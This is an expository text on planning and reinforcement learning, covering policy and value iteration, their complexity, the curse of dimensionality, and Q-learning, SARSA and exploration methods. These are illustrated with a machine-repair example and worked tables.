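The new policy is never worse than the old one, because taking its action once and then going back to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same argument applies at every later step, so the new policy can replace the old one entirely without any loss. If no switch helps in any state, the current values satisfy the optimality equation, so the policy is optimal. Every round before that gives a strictly better policy, and there are only finitely many policies, so the process must end.

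Policy iteration usually needs few rounds. Rawat explains this by comparing it to Newton's method for solving equations. With a single unknown value V, each policy corresponds to a straight line, its reward plus γV, and the maximum over policies is a curve made of pieces of these lines. The solution is where this curve meets the diagonal, so that the maximum equals V. Value iteration approaches it in ever smaller steps, while policy iteration follows the current policy's line to the diagonal and then switches lines. In an economic growth model with 1,000 states, Rawat's value iteration took 567 rounds and about 31 seconds, while policy iteration took 11 rounds and less than a second.

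### Choosing an action

Suppose the workshop's manager has a worn machine and knows only the state values, 30 for good and 20 for worn. These values don't show which action leads to the good state or what it costs. To choose, the manager has to look up the rewards and transition probabilities and calculate 2 + 0.8 × 20 and −4 + 0.8 × 30. With the action values, the manager just compares 18 with 20 and repairs the machine.

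Sutton and Barto describe the action-value function as a store of the results of all these one-step calculations. This takes a larger table than storing state values, with one entry for each state-action pair. The stored results are only a small convenience for a planner that knows the dynamics, but they let an agent without the dynamics choose actions, which it could not do from state values alone, even if it knew them exactly.

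Action values have another advantage for learning. In the equation for V*, the planner averages over next states for every action before taking the maximum. In the equation for Q*, the maximum is inside the average, so one observed step, such as running a good machine, earning 10 and finding it worn, gives one sample of the quantity inside the average.

### What exact planning costs

Calculating action values from the dynamics requires writing the dynamics down first. With n states and m actions, the full table has n²m probabilities, or ten million for 1,000 states and ten actions. Simulating a problem is often much easier than writing out its probabilities. In Sutton and Barto's example, a car-rental firm has two branches, each with room for 20 cars. A few random draws simulate a day's rentals and returns, but the probability of going from one pair of stock levels to another is a sum over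 every combination of rentals and returns that produces the change.

One sweep of value iteration takes on the order of n²m operations, because each of the nm state-action pairs needs an average over up to n next states. It takes fewer if every action leads to only a few possible states. Each step of policy iteration takes the same number of operations to improve the policy, plus up to about n³ to evaluate it, as Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) set out in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*.

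The number of rounds is harder to bound. Suppose an owner can sell a machine today for 3.99 or lease it out, which pays nothing now and 1 in every later period. With γ at 0.8, leasing is worth 4, slightly more than selling. Value iteration from zero counts only the first few payments in its early rounds, and it first prefers leasing in round 28. If the price is 3.999999, that happens in round 70. This number grows without bound as the price approaches 4, while the states and actions stay the same, so no limit based on the numbers of states and actions alone can hold. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) shows this with a simple example. Policy iteration values the lease exactly and finds the better action at its first comparison.

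An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic operations grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that policy iteration is strongly polynomial when the discount factor is fixed. This result does not hold when the discount factor can be arbitrarily close to 1. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, built problems with no randomness and at most two actions per state in which policy iteration counts through the binary numbers one at a time, so the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states.

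This is a worst-case result, and the construction is extreme. A million rounds would need about 2,400 states, since each binary digit takes 118, and a discount factor that differs from 1 only after more than 1,400 decimal places. For problems without randomness, Zhong and Ye also point to a version that is strongly polynomial for any discount factor. It switches only the one state where the improvement is largest, then evaluates the policy again.

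There is now a stronger guarantee for all MDPs, through linear programming, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. For the repair problem, the planner looks for the smallest g + w such that

g ≥ 10 + 0.8(½g + ½w), g ≥ −4 + 0.8g, w ≥ 2 + 0.8w, w ≥ −4 + 0.8g,

with one inequality for each pair of state and action. The solution is again 30 and 20. In October 2026, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, still described a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming in general as an outstanding open question. A month later OpenAI had one, as Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. An internal AI model at the company produced the work, and its proofs are machine-checked, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves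 the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. Since every discounted MDP with known dynamics is a linear program, planning is strongly polynomial whatever the discount factor. This settles a question of principle and doesn't yet change practice, where Sutton and Barto put the limit for linear programming at about a hundredth of the states that dynamic programming can handle.

### The curse of dimensionality

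All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states, which is usually the problem. Suppose the workshop has thirty machines, each good or worn, and one mechanic who can repair one machine per period. A state must describe all thirty machines, so there are 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. With 31 actions (repair one of the machines or none), a full sweep could take 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is about 1,100 years at a billion operations a second. Each variable added to the state description multiplies the number of states, and Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

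Rawat's figures for John Rust's bus-engine problem show that the curse of dimensionality makes sweeps impractical with only a few buses. With 175 levels of mileage per bus and a billion operations a second, a sweep for one bus takes 61 microseconds. With a joint replacement decision, a sweep takes about three days for three buses and 27 million years for five.

Sutton and Barto argue that the difficulty lies in the problem and not in dynamic programming, which copes with large state sets better than linear programming or a direct search through policies. Complexity theory partly supports them. In 1989 Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis studied problems in which states and actions are continuous quantities and the rewards and probabilities change smoothly with them. They asked how many times any algorithm must look up a reward or a probability to get every state's value within ε of the truth.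 With s state variables and a action variables, the answer is on the order of

(1/((1 − γ)²ε)) raised to the power 2s + a.

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a problem with one state variable and one action variable needs on the order of 10¹² look-ups, and a second state variable raises this to 10²⁰. The proof that no algorithm can do better constructs two problems that differ only at points that an algorithm with too few look-ups has not checked. Fewer look-ups are needed if, from every state and under every action, some fixed share of the probability lands in the same place, so that the starting point gradually stops mattering. One factor of 1 − γ then drops out of the bracket while the exponent stays the same, and the two figures fall to 10⁹ and 10¹⁵.

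The theorem covers deterministic algorithms, continuous actions and the worst case, so any method that avoids it must drop one of these conditions or compute less than a value for every state. In 1997 Rust showed that an algorithm can avoid the curse of dimensionality by sampling next states at random, for a class of problems with finitely many actions. Robert Bray showed in 2022 that this class is narrow, because all but a vanishing fraction of the state variables must behave almost like independent, uniformly random noise. This is hardly true of the wear on a machine.

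Another way is to plan only for the current state. Michael Kearns and colleagues showed in 2002 that a planner with a simulator can do this with an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner simulates a few outcomes of each action, then a few outcomes of each action from each resulting state, and so on, as far ahead as rewards still matter. The computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the repair problem, rewards more than 18 steps ahead add at most 0.9 to the return. Looking 18 steps ahead with ten samples per action would take about 2.6 × 10²³ simulated steps, although the problem is small enough to solve by hand with value iteration. The method makes sense for enormous state sets and short horizons.

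The most useful way to handle so many states is to exploit the system's structure. If each of the thirty machines had its own mechanic, the planner could solve the two-state problem for one machine and apply the answer to all of them. The parts of real systems are rarely this independent, but many are close. Rawat gives the example of a system with two actions and 100 components, each in one of ten conditions, which has 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of state and action. If each component's next condition depends only on the action and the current conditions of two components, all the dynamics can be described with 200 combinations of action and conditions per component, or 20,000 in total.

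This has two limits. Lu and colleagues' theorem, which Rawat cites, gives the number of samples needed to estimate the dynamics, but ordinary value iteration on the estimated model would still have to visit every state. The small links that the planner ignores also leave an error that more data can't remove. If the simplified probabilities are off by one in ten thousand, the guarantee allows an error in the values of 0.009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 at γ = 0.99.

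### Where exact planning is still the right tool

Sutton and Barto say that dynamic programming can, in practice, solve problems with millions of states. Many real decision problems have fewer states than that, or can be reduced to fewer by sensible rounding, such as grouping a bus's mileage into 175 levels. The car-rental problem has 441 states. Starting from the policy of never moving cars between branches, policy iteration found the best policy after four improvements.

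For problems of this size with known dynamics, there is little reason to learn by trial and error. Planning doesn't require making mistakes on real machines, it gives rare events their proper weight even if nobody has seen one, and the contraction property bounds the remaining error. In Rawat's simulations, exact planning generally matches or beats learning from samples wherever a computer can carry it out. Exact planning is also the best way to test a learning method, since it supplies the true values to compare against.

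These results depend on the table being correct. If a worn machine actually broke down for good one time in ten, value iteration on this table would still converge to 30 and 20, but those would not be the workshop's true values.

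## Learning action values from experience

In 1987 Christopher Watkins, who worked on artificial intelligence at Philips in England, read a paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson about a program that learned to balance a pole. He wanted a theory that would explain why the program worked, and found one in a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus. But the book's methods needed the full table of rewards and probabilities, and they didn't look like learning. Watkins recalls in a short history that this led him to ask whether a small animal or agent living inside a Markov decision process could learn the best policy without knowing the process's structure, and how much it would have to remember.

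Watkins's thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treats learning as dynamic programming that an agent carries out incrementally, using one observed step in place of the transition probabilities a planner would use. Its simplest algorithm, Q-learning, builds on the older ideas of averaging returns and learning from later estimates.

### Averaging returns

The value of an action is an expected return, so an agent can estimate it by taking the action many times, adding up the discounted rewards that follow each time, and averaging the totals. Methods that do this are called Monte Carlo methods.

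Suppose the workshop runs its machine when good and repairs it when worn. To estimate the value of a repair, the agent records the rewards for about twenty periods, after which rewards can add at most 0.6 to the return. A repair is worth 20 on average, but the return after a single repair has a standard deviation of 4.6 because the time the machine takes to wear out varies. The average of 100 independent returns has a standard deviation of about 0.5.

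Monte Carlo methods need no transition probabilities. Sutton and Barto suggest that they may also suffer less when the state description fails the Markov condition, because they never use the estimate for one state to work out the value of another. However, the agent learns nothing from a repair until the return is complete, and in a problem without an end it has to decide when to stop adding up rewards. Each return also includes the effects of everything the agent did later, including any experiments.

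### Learning from the next estimate

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, studied a way of learning to predict without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, and puts the chance at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday and then moves every forecast towards what happened. A temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used the same idea in 1959, but nobody had a good theory of why it worked.

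For a policy that the agent keeps fixed, the simplest TD method changes the value of a state s after each step by

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the arrow means "becomes". The quantity r + γV(s′) is the target, and the bracket is the TD error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. Since the target contains another estimate, this is an example of bootstrapping.

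Monte Carlo and TD errors are closely related. In an example from Sutton and Barto, a driver leaving the office expects a journey of 30 minutes. The driver revises the total to 40 when it rains, 35 after a quick stretch of highway, 40 behind a slow truck and 43 on reaching the home street, and gets home after 43. The changes of 10, −5, 5, 3 and 0 are the TD errors, and they add up to 13, the Monte Carlo error in the original prediction. A Monte Carlo method would move every prediction towards 43 after the driver got home, while a TD method would move each prediction towards the next one.

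Learning one estimate from another often makes better use of data than learning only from observed returns. Suppose the data consist of eight short histories. One began in state A, moved to state B with a reward of 0, and ended with another reward of 0. The other seven began in B and ended at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. State B is worth about ¾. A Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, because the only return from A was 0. A TD method that goes over the eight histories until its estimates settle gives A a value of ¾, because A led to B.

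A value of 0 fits the data perfectly, but if the process is Markov, ¾ should predict new histories better. Sutton and Barto explain that, in general, TD learning on a fixed set of data converges to the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. In their simulations of a random walk over five states, TD estimates were consistently closer to the true values than Monte Carlo estimates. At the time, nobody had proved that either method is faster in general.

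### Q-learning

State values are not enough for an agent that has to choose actions without knowing the dynamics. Q-learning applies the TD idea to action values instead:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)],

with the maximum over the next action a′. The target is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, with the reward that the agent received in place of the expected reward, and the next state that it reached in place of the average over next states.

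The agent can use a single observed next state in place of the transition probabilities because the environment produces next states with those probabilities. Suppose the estimates are already correct, at 30 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one. Running a good machine gives a target of 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34 if it stays good and 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26 if it wears out. Each happens half the time, so the targets average 30, the number a planner would calculate from the table. The agent averages the targets by moving its estimate part of the way towards each new one, without having to work out that the chance is one half.

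Here are six steps in the repair problem, starting from estimates of zero, with a step size of 0.5.

| Step | What happens | Target | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | run good machine, stays good | 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | run good machine, wears out | 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | run worn machine | 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | repair worn machine | −4 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
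| 5 | run good machine, wears out | 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8 | 7.5 | 9.15 |
| 6 | repair worn machine | −4 + 0.8 × 9.15 = 3.32 | 1 | 2.16 |

The agent now values repairing a worn machine at 2.16 and running it at 1, so it prefers to repair, even though it has never seen the transition probabilities and every repair has cost it 4. The target for a repair includes the estimated value of a good machine. By step 4 the agent has learned that good machines earn money, so this target is positive despite the cost.

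The true values are 20 for repairing and 18 for running, so the agent ranks the two actions correctly long before its estimates are accurate, as the planner does in value iteration. The agent was a little lucky here, since a different sequence of wear could have delayed the second repair.

With a constant step size of 0.5, the estimates would never settle. Even if every estimate were exactly right, the next run of a good machine would move its value from 30 to either 32 or 28. To average out this randomness, the agent has to reduce the step size as it gathers experience.

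### Learning about one policy while following another

The Q-learning target uses the maximum value over next actions, whether or not the agent takes the action with that value. The agent can therefore experiment and still learn the values of the best policy. This is called off-policy learning because the agent learns about a different policy from the one that produces its data. In on-policy learning, the agent learns the value of its own behaviour, including the effect of its experiments.

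Rummery and Niranjan (1994) introduced the best-known on-policy counterpart to Q-learning. It was later named SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action that each update uses. The update target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next.

Suppose that, after the six steps above, the agent runs the good machine, finds it worn, and then runs it again to explore. The Q-learning target is 10 + 0.8 × 2.16 = 11.73, because repairing has the higher estimated value when the machine is worn. The SARSA target is 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8, because the agent chose to run the worn machine.

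Expected SARSA replaces the value of the next action with the average value of all the actions the agent could take, weighted by the probability of taking each. If the agent repairs a worn machine 95% of the time, the target is 11.68. Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) showed in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* that these updates vary less than SARSA's. If the environment has no randomness, the updates have no variance, and the agent can use a step size of 1.

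In the repair problem, on-policy learning changes the values but not the decisions. An agent that keeps taking the worse action one time in twenty should learn a value of 18.5 for repairing a worn machine and 16.7 for running it, compared with 20 and 18 under the best policy.

Sutton and Barto give an example in which the decisions do change. An agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal, and a cliff runs along the edge between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent is ε-greedy, meaning it takes a random action with small probability ε, here 0.1, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

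Q-learning finds the shortest path, along the edge of the cliff, and the agent sometimes falls off because of its random moves. SARSA finds a longer path further from the edge, and the agent collects more reward during learning. A tenth of the agent's moves are random, and one in four of those goes towards the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% chance of a fall and lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Over ten squares, falls therefore reduce the reward by about 25 on average, while moving one row further away adds two moves.

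The path along the edge, which Q-learning learns, is best for an agent that will eventually stop making random moves, while the detour that SARSA learns is better for an agent that will keep making them. Falls in a simulator do no damage, so a designer can let the agent fall while it learns and then switch off the random moves. The SARSA values are more useful for a robot that learns on a real cliff or keeps experimenting throughout its life.

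The same effect can occur in a deterministic problem with only three states, which Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) describe in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. In one state, two actions are worth 75.8 and 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, their values become 58.6 and 58.8, which reverses their order. They proved that SARSA nevertheless converges to the values of the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action but in the limit always takes the one with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy agent can achieve this by making ε in each state inversely proportional to the number of visits to that state.

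Expected SARSA can also learn off-policy, since its average can use any policy's action probabilities. If that policy always takes the highest-valued action, Expected SARSA becomes Q-learning. On the cliff-walking task, it did better than both SARSA and Q-learning over the first 100 episodes at every step size that van Seijen and colleagues tried. Ordinary SARSA with a large step size performed worse after 100,000 episodes than after 100, because its values diverged. Expected SARSA needs slightly more arithmetic per update, and the extra amount grows with the number of actions.

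### Looking several steps ahead

One-step updates pass information back slowly. If the only reward is at the end of a corridor, the first trip changes only the value of the last step, the second can change the value of the step before it, and so on. Watkins uses a grid of 500 by 500 squares to show students how slowly the values spread back from the target.

An agent can look further ahead by using several real rewards before it turns to an estimate. The n-step return is

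r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ),

where sₙ is the state after n steps. With n = 1 this is the TD target, and with no limit on n it is the full Monte Carlo return. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, describe the last term as a correction, because it fills in for the rewards that the agent has not waited to see.

The choice of n trades bias against variance. Bias is the gap between the average target and the true value, and variance measures how much the targets scatter around their average. The table shows both for repairing a worn machine, an action worth 20, when the agent follows the best policy.

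| Steps | Average target while all estimates are 0 | Standard deviation of the target once estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| no limit | 20 | 4.6 |

At first, the one-step target is badly wrong because it includes the cost of the repair but none of the benefit. Once the estimates are right, it is the best of the five, because a repair always leads to a good machine, so the target is exactly 20 every time. The longer returns then only add random variation from later periods.

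The worst error of the average n-step return over all states is at most γⁿ times the worst error of the estimates it uses. With γ at 0.8, five steps cut the worst error to a third or less. This bound applies only to the average, and a single long return can be far from it. Sutton and Barto compared different values of n on a random walk over 19 states, and intermediate values gave the lowest error over the first ten episodes.

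Longer returns also make off-policy learning harder. Suppose the agent repairs a worn machine and then, to explore, repairs it again even though it is now in good condition. The two-step target for the first repair is −4 − 0.8 × 4 + 0.64 × 30 = 12, although that repair is worth 20 under the best policy. The target is too low because it includes the effect of the unnecessary second repair.

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each update by a weight, which is the probability of the later actions under the policy the agent wants to learn about divided by their probability under the policy it followed. A return that contains a needless repair gets a weight of zero, because the best policy never makes one. But the weights can become extreme. If the agent chooses between two actions at random and learns from ten-step returns, on average one return in 512 contains nine later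 actions that all match the best policy, and that return gets a weight of 512. One-step Q-learning doesn't need these weights, because its target contains no later actions from the agent's own behaviour.

### Does Q-learning converge?

Watkins's thesis only sketched a proof that Q-learning reaches the right values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out to Watkins that the sketch did not show convergence with probability 1. Convergence with probability 1 means that the estimates settle on the correct values in every run, except possibly for a set of runs with total probability zero.

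The distinction matters because an estimate can be right on average and still never converge. Dayan and Sejnowski give the example of independent draws from one distribution, which all have the same expected value but keep varying.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, supplied the full proof. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.
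- The discount factor is less than 1.
- The rewards are bounded, so no reward is larger in size than some fixed number.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.
- The step sizes lie between 0 and 1. For each pair, the step sizes used in its updates add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

Under these conditions, every entry in the table converges to its value in Q* with probability 1, whatever the starting estimates. The data don't have to come from one continuous run, so the agent could learn from a shuffled log.

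The condition on step sizes implies that the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, because a finite number of step sizes between 0 and 1 can't add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan accept that this is a strong requirement, but argue that no method could guarantee finding the best policy under a weaker one. The problem of exploration is how an agent can keep trying every action without giving up too much reward.

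Step sizes of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy the condition. If the steps shrink too fast, the starting guess permanently affects the estimates. With steps of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, for example, the guess always keeps at least half of its weight. If the steps don't shrink at all, the estimates keep fluctuating, as they did between 28 and 32.

### The card game

The proof treats the agent's history as a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of experience. The cards are stacked with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the starting estimates.

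A player in some state chooses an action and searches down the stack for the newest card with the same state and action. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the step size on the card. On heads, the player receives the reward and moves to the next state written on the card, and only the older cards remain in play. On tails, the player throws the card away and looks for the next match. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the starting estimate, and the game ends.

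The six steps in the repair problem become six cards. A player who chooses to repair a worn machine finds card 6 first. Heads gives a reward of −4 and a good machine with five cards left. That position is worth 9.15 with the best play, so heads is worth −4 + 0.8 × 9.15 = 3.32. Tails leads to card 4, where heads is worth 2 and tails leads to the bottom card, which is worth 0. Repairing is therefore worth ½ × 3.32 + ¼ × 2 = 2.16, exactly the Q-learning estimate after six updates.

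Watkins and Dayan show that, for any stack of cards, the values under the best play in the game are the current Q-learning estimates. They then prove that the game becomes more like the real problem as the stack grows. With enough cards, the conditions on step sizes ensure that average rewards and the frequencies of next states are nearly the same in the game as in the real process. A player who starts high in a tall stack also takes many turns to reach the early cards near the bottom, so discounting makes what happens there almost irrelevant. The best values in the game therefore approach Q*, and so do the estimates.

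The proof also covers a discount factor of 1 if every policy eventually reaches a goal state that ends the task. It doesn't extend easily to updates that use rewards from several steps.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, pointed out that the proof also implicitly treats the step sizes for each pair as fixed in advance, including the zeros for pairs that the agent doesn't update. This excludes an agent that uses what it has learned to choose what to try next, as an ε-greedy agent does. Tsitsiklis gave a different proof that lets the choice depend on everything that has happened so far, but not on the random outcome still to come. The new proof also allows unbounded rewards with finite variance.

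Many programs also differ from the 1992 version by using one step size for the whole table, which shrinks at every time step and not just when the pair in question is visited. Infinitely many visits to each pair are then not enough to guarantee convergence. For example, if the step size at time t is 1/t and the agent tries some action only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the step sizes for that action add up to 2, and the first sample's weight in the estimate never falls below about 29%.

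*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives a proof for this version that the proof checker Lean has verified. The proof covers data from one continuing run under a fixed policy. Zhang formalized it because convergence proofs in this field are delicate, and some published ones for related algorithms have turned out to be wrong.

### Speed and size

Q-learning can converge extremely slowly, even when nothing is random. In a problem with one state, one action and a reward of 1 in every period, the true value is 5 when γ is 0.8. With step sizes of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, Q-learning starting from zero reaches about 3.65 after a thousand updates and 4.66 after a million. It needs about 14 billion updates to get within 1% of the true value, whereas value iteration needs 21 rounds. Q-learning is slow here because the target rises only as the estimate does, while the steps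 keep shrinking. If each step size is raised to the power 0.7, the convergence theorem still applies and about a thousand updates are enough to get within 1%.

Later work gives guarantees for a finite number of samples. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) analyses a constant step size chosen for the desired accuracy. The number of samples in its guarantee is inversely proportional to how often the agent tries its least-tried state-action pair. In the repair problem, an agent that follows the best policy but takes the other action one time in twenty runs a worn machine in only one period out of sixty. If it takes the other action a tenth as often, that falls to one in 600, and the guarantee requires ten times as much data.

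The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), matters even more. Earlier upper bounds on the number of samples needed grew at least as fast as its fifth power, and *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) reduced this to the fourth power. Even so, raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by 160,000. Q-learning is inefficient partly because it uses each observation only once, and Tsitsiklis noted that methods that estimate the transition probabilities can be much faster.

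The theorem also applies only when the action values are stored in a table. For the workshop with thirty machines and one mechanic, the table would have about 33 billion entries, and the agent would have to update each one repeatedly. A practical agent for that workshop therefore cannot use a table, and Watkins had already shown in 1989 that Q-learning without one may fail to converge to the right values.

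## Trial and error: how the agent explores

Q-learning converges to the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but its update rule doesn't determine which action to try next. The agent can exploit what it has already learned to earn reward, by taking the action with the highest estimated value, or explore by taking another action to find out its value.

An agent that only exploits may never correct a wrong estimate. Suppose all four estimates in the repair problem start at zero, and the agent happens to run the first worn machine it meets. It earns 2, so its estimate for running a worn machine rises above zero, while its estimate for repairing one stays at zero. From then on it always runs worn machines. Its estimate for running them settles at 10, which is correct for a workshop that never repairs anything, but its estimate for repairing them stays wrong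 because the agent never tries it.

A single repair might not help. If the agent repairs a worn machine before it has learned that good machines earn money, the target is −4. With a step size of 0.5, the estimated value of repairing falls to −2, and the agent never repairs a machine again.

An ε-greedy agent avoids this trap by making occasional random moves, but these lower its average reward for as long as it keeps exploring. In the repair problem, the best policy earns 5.33 per period on average. An agent that knows this policy but takes the other action one time in twenty earns 4.97, about 7% less.

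Random moves also spread information unevenly. On Watkins's grid of 500 by 500 squares, an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 starts with estimates below the true values. Each time it reaches the target, it starts again from a random square. Halfway through learning, the high values extend outward from the target in long fingers. A low estimate rises only when the agent moves to a square with a higher one, so values grow along whatever routes the random moves happened to find. Once a route works, the agent mostly keeps to it, even if a better one runs beside it. Watkins calls these routes "path habits" and concludes that reinforcement learning is in a sense only half an algorithm, the other half being the control of exploration.

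### The combination lock

Random exploration eventually works on the grid, but it is nearly useless on a problem called the combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) traces this problem back at least to a 1993 paper by Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons.

In a simple version, the lock is a chain of H states with two actions in each. The right action leads to the next state, and the wrong one ends the attempt and returns the agent to the start. The only reward is 1, for taking the right action in the last state. If the estimates start at zero, they all stay at zero until the first success, so the agent has nothing to exploit and chooses at random. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/2ᴴ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 when H is 20.

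The first success helps little because one-step Q-learning passes value back only one state per trip. The agent must keep getting far along the chain by luck, and learning the whole combination takes about 2.1 million attempts on average.

An agent can do even worse than random. Suppose it breaks ties by taking the first action in its list and explores with ε at 0.1. If ten of the twenty right actions are listed second, it succeeds in about one of every 17 trillion attempts.

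*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts the lock with bandit problems, where ε-greedy exploration learns more slowly than the best methods but still has a useful guarantee. Every action in a bandit problem is always available, so occasional random choices test them all, whereas in the lock the agent can test the tenth action only after getting the first nine right.

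Yet the lock is easy for a methodical agent. It can see whether it moved forward or back, so one mistake in a state reveals the right action there. An agent that never repeated a mistake would open a 20-step lock by its 21st attempt at the latest. If it guessed at random in each new state, it would need 11 attempts on average.

### Optimistic starting values

One way to get this behaviour is to start every estimate at 1, the most that an attempt can earn. A wrong action ends the attempt with nothing, so its estimate falls below 1. A right action leads to a state whose best estimate is still 1, so without discounting the action's estimate stays at 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it never repeats a mistake and makes no deliberate random moves.

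This works reliably because the lock involves no chance. In a noisy problem, a run of bad luck can push the estimate for a good action below the others, and the agent may then abandon it. High starting values can also cause too much exploration. Watkins says they make the agent "pathologically exploratory", which does no harm on his small grid but is undesirable in a larger problem. In the workshop with thirty machines, an agent with high starting values would have 33 billion state-action pairs to rule out.

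### Bonuses for rarely tried actions

A bonus raises the estimate of an action that the agent has seldom tried and shrinks as the agent tries it more. Jin and colleagues added one to Q-learning for problems made up of episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a separate table of estimates for each step of the episode. All estimates start at H, the highest possible return, and the update is

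Q(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q(s,a) + α[r + V(s′) + b],

where V(s′) is the highest estimate in the next state, capped at H. The bonus b is proportional to √(H³/t), apart from a logarithmic factor, where t is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step. The bonus therefore halves each time t quadruples.

The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. On the lock, the high estimates for untried actions far along the chain feed back through V(s′) to the actions that lead there, so the agent keeps returning to the furthest state it has reached.

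The proof requires bonuses large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is ever below the true value. An action can then look best either because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and in the second case trying it lowers the estimate. The loss in any episode is at most the gap between the agent's estimate and the true value of its policy, and these gaps shrink with experience.

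Researchers measure how well an agent explores by its regret, the total expected reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start. The table gives the regret after T steps for S states and A actions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy, estimates starting at zero | on a lock, at least the smaller of T and Aᴴᐟ² |
| Q-learning with the bonus above | at most √(H⁴SAT) |
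| Q-learning with a bonus that also uses the variance of next-state values | at most √(H³SAT) for large T |
| Any algorithm, on the hardest problems | at least √(H²SAT) |

With bonuses, quadrupling the number of steps T halves the bound on the average regret per step. Jin and colleagues were the first to prove such a bound for a method that neither estimates the transition probabilities nor has a simulator that it can start from any state. Under ε-greedy exploration, regret can keep growing in proportion to T for a number of steps that is exponential in the episode length H.

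The guarantee covers every problem of a given size, so it can be very loose for a particular one. For example, suppose an agent has to find a policy within ½ of the best return on a lock, where at each step it is either on the right path or off it. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for the simpler bonus is about 2.6 million attempts for a 20-step lock, which is more than random guessing needs for its first success. For 40 steps, the bound is about 41 million attempts, while guessing needs about a trillion.

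With a step size of 1/t, early targets based on poor estimates count as much as later ones. Jin and colleagues instead use (H + 1)/(H + t), which in effect averages only the most recent 1/H of the targets. They call this choice crucial for avoiding regret exponential in H.

### Acting on a sampled belief

In posterior sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible environments. At the start of each episode it samples one environment from this distribution, works out the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution based on what happened. The idea began in 1933 as a method for choosing between actions of unknown value.

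On the lock, the agent might start by believing that both actions are equally likely to be right in each state. Each draw is then a complete guess at the combination, consistent with everything the agent has learned so far. The agent follows its guess until the first mistake, which reveals one more right action. It therefore opens the 20-step lock on its 11th attempt on average, like the optimistic agent.

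Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that the expected regret of posterior sampling, averaged over the agent's initial distribution, grows no faster than HS√(AT), ignoring logarithms. In their simulations, posterior sampling did much better than an optimistic algorithm with a similar guarantee. They suggest that optimistic methods often keep too many possibilities open, because they allow for the worst plausible error in every state and action at once. However, posterior sampling needs a model to sample from, and the agent must solve the sampled model in every episode. A model-free variant keeps several sets of action values and follows one for a whole episode.

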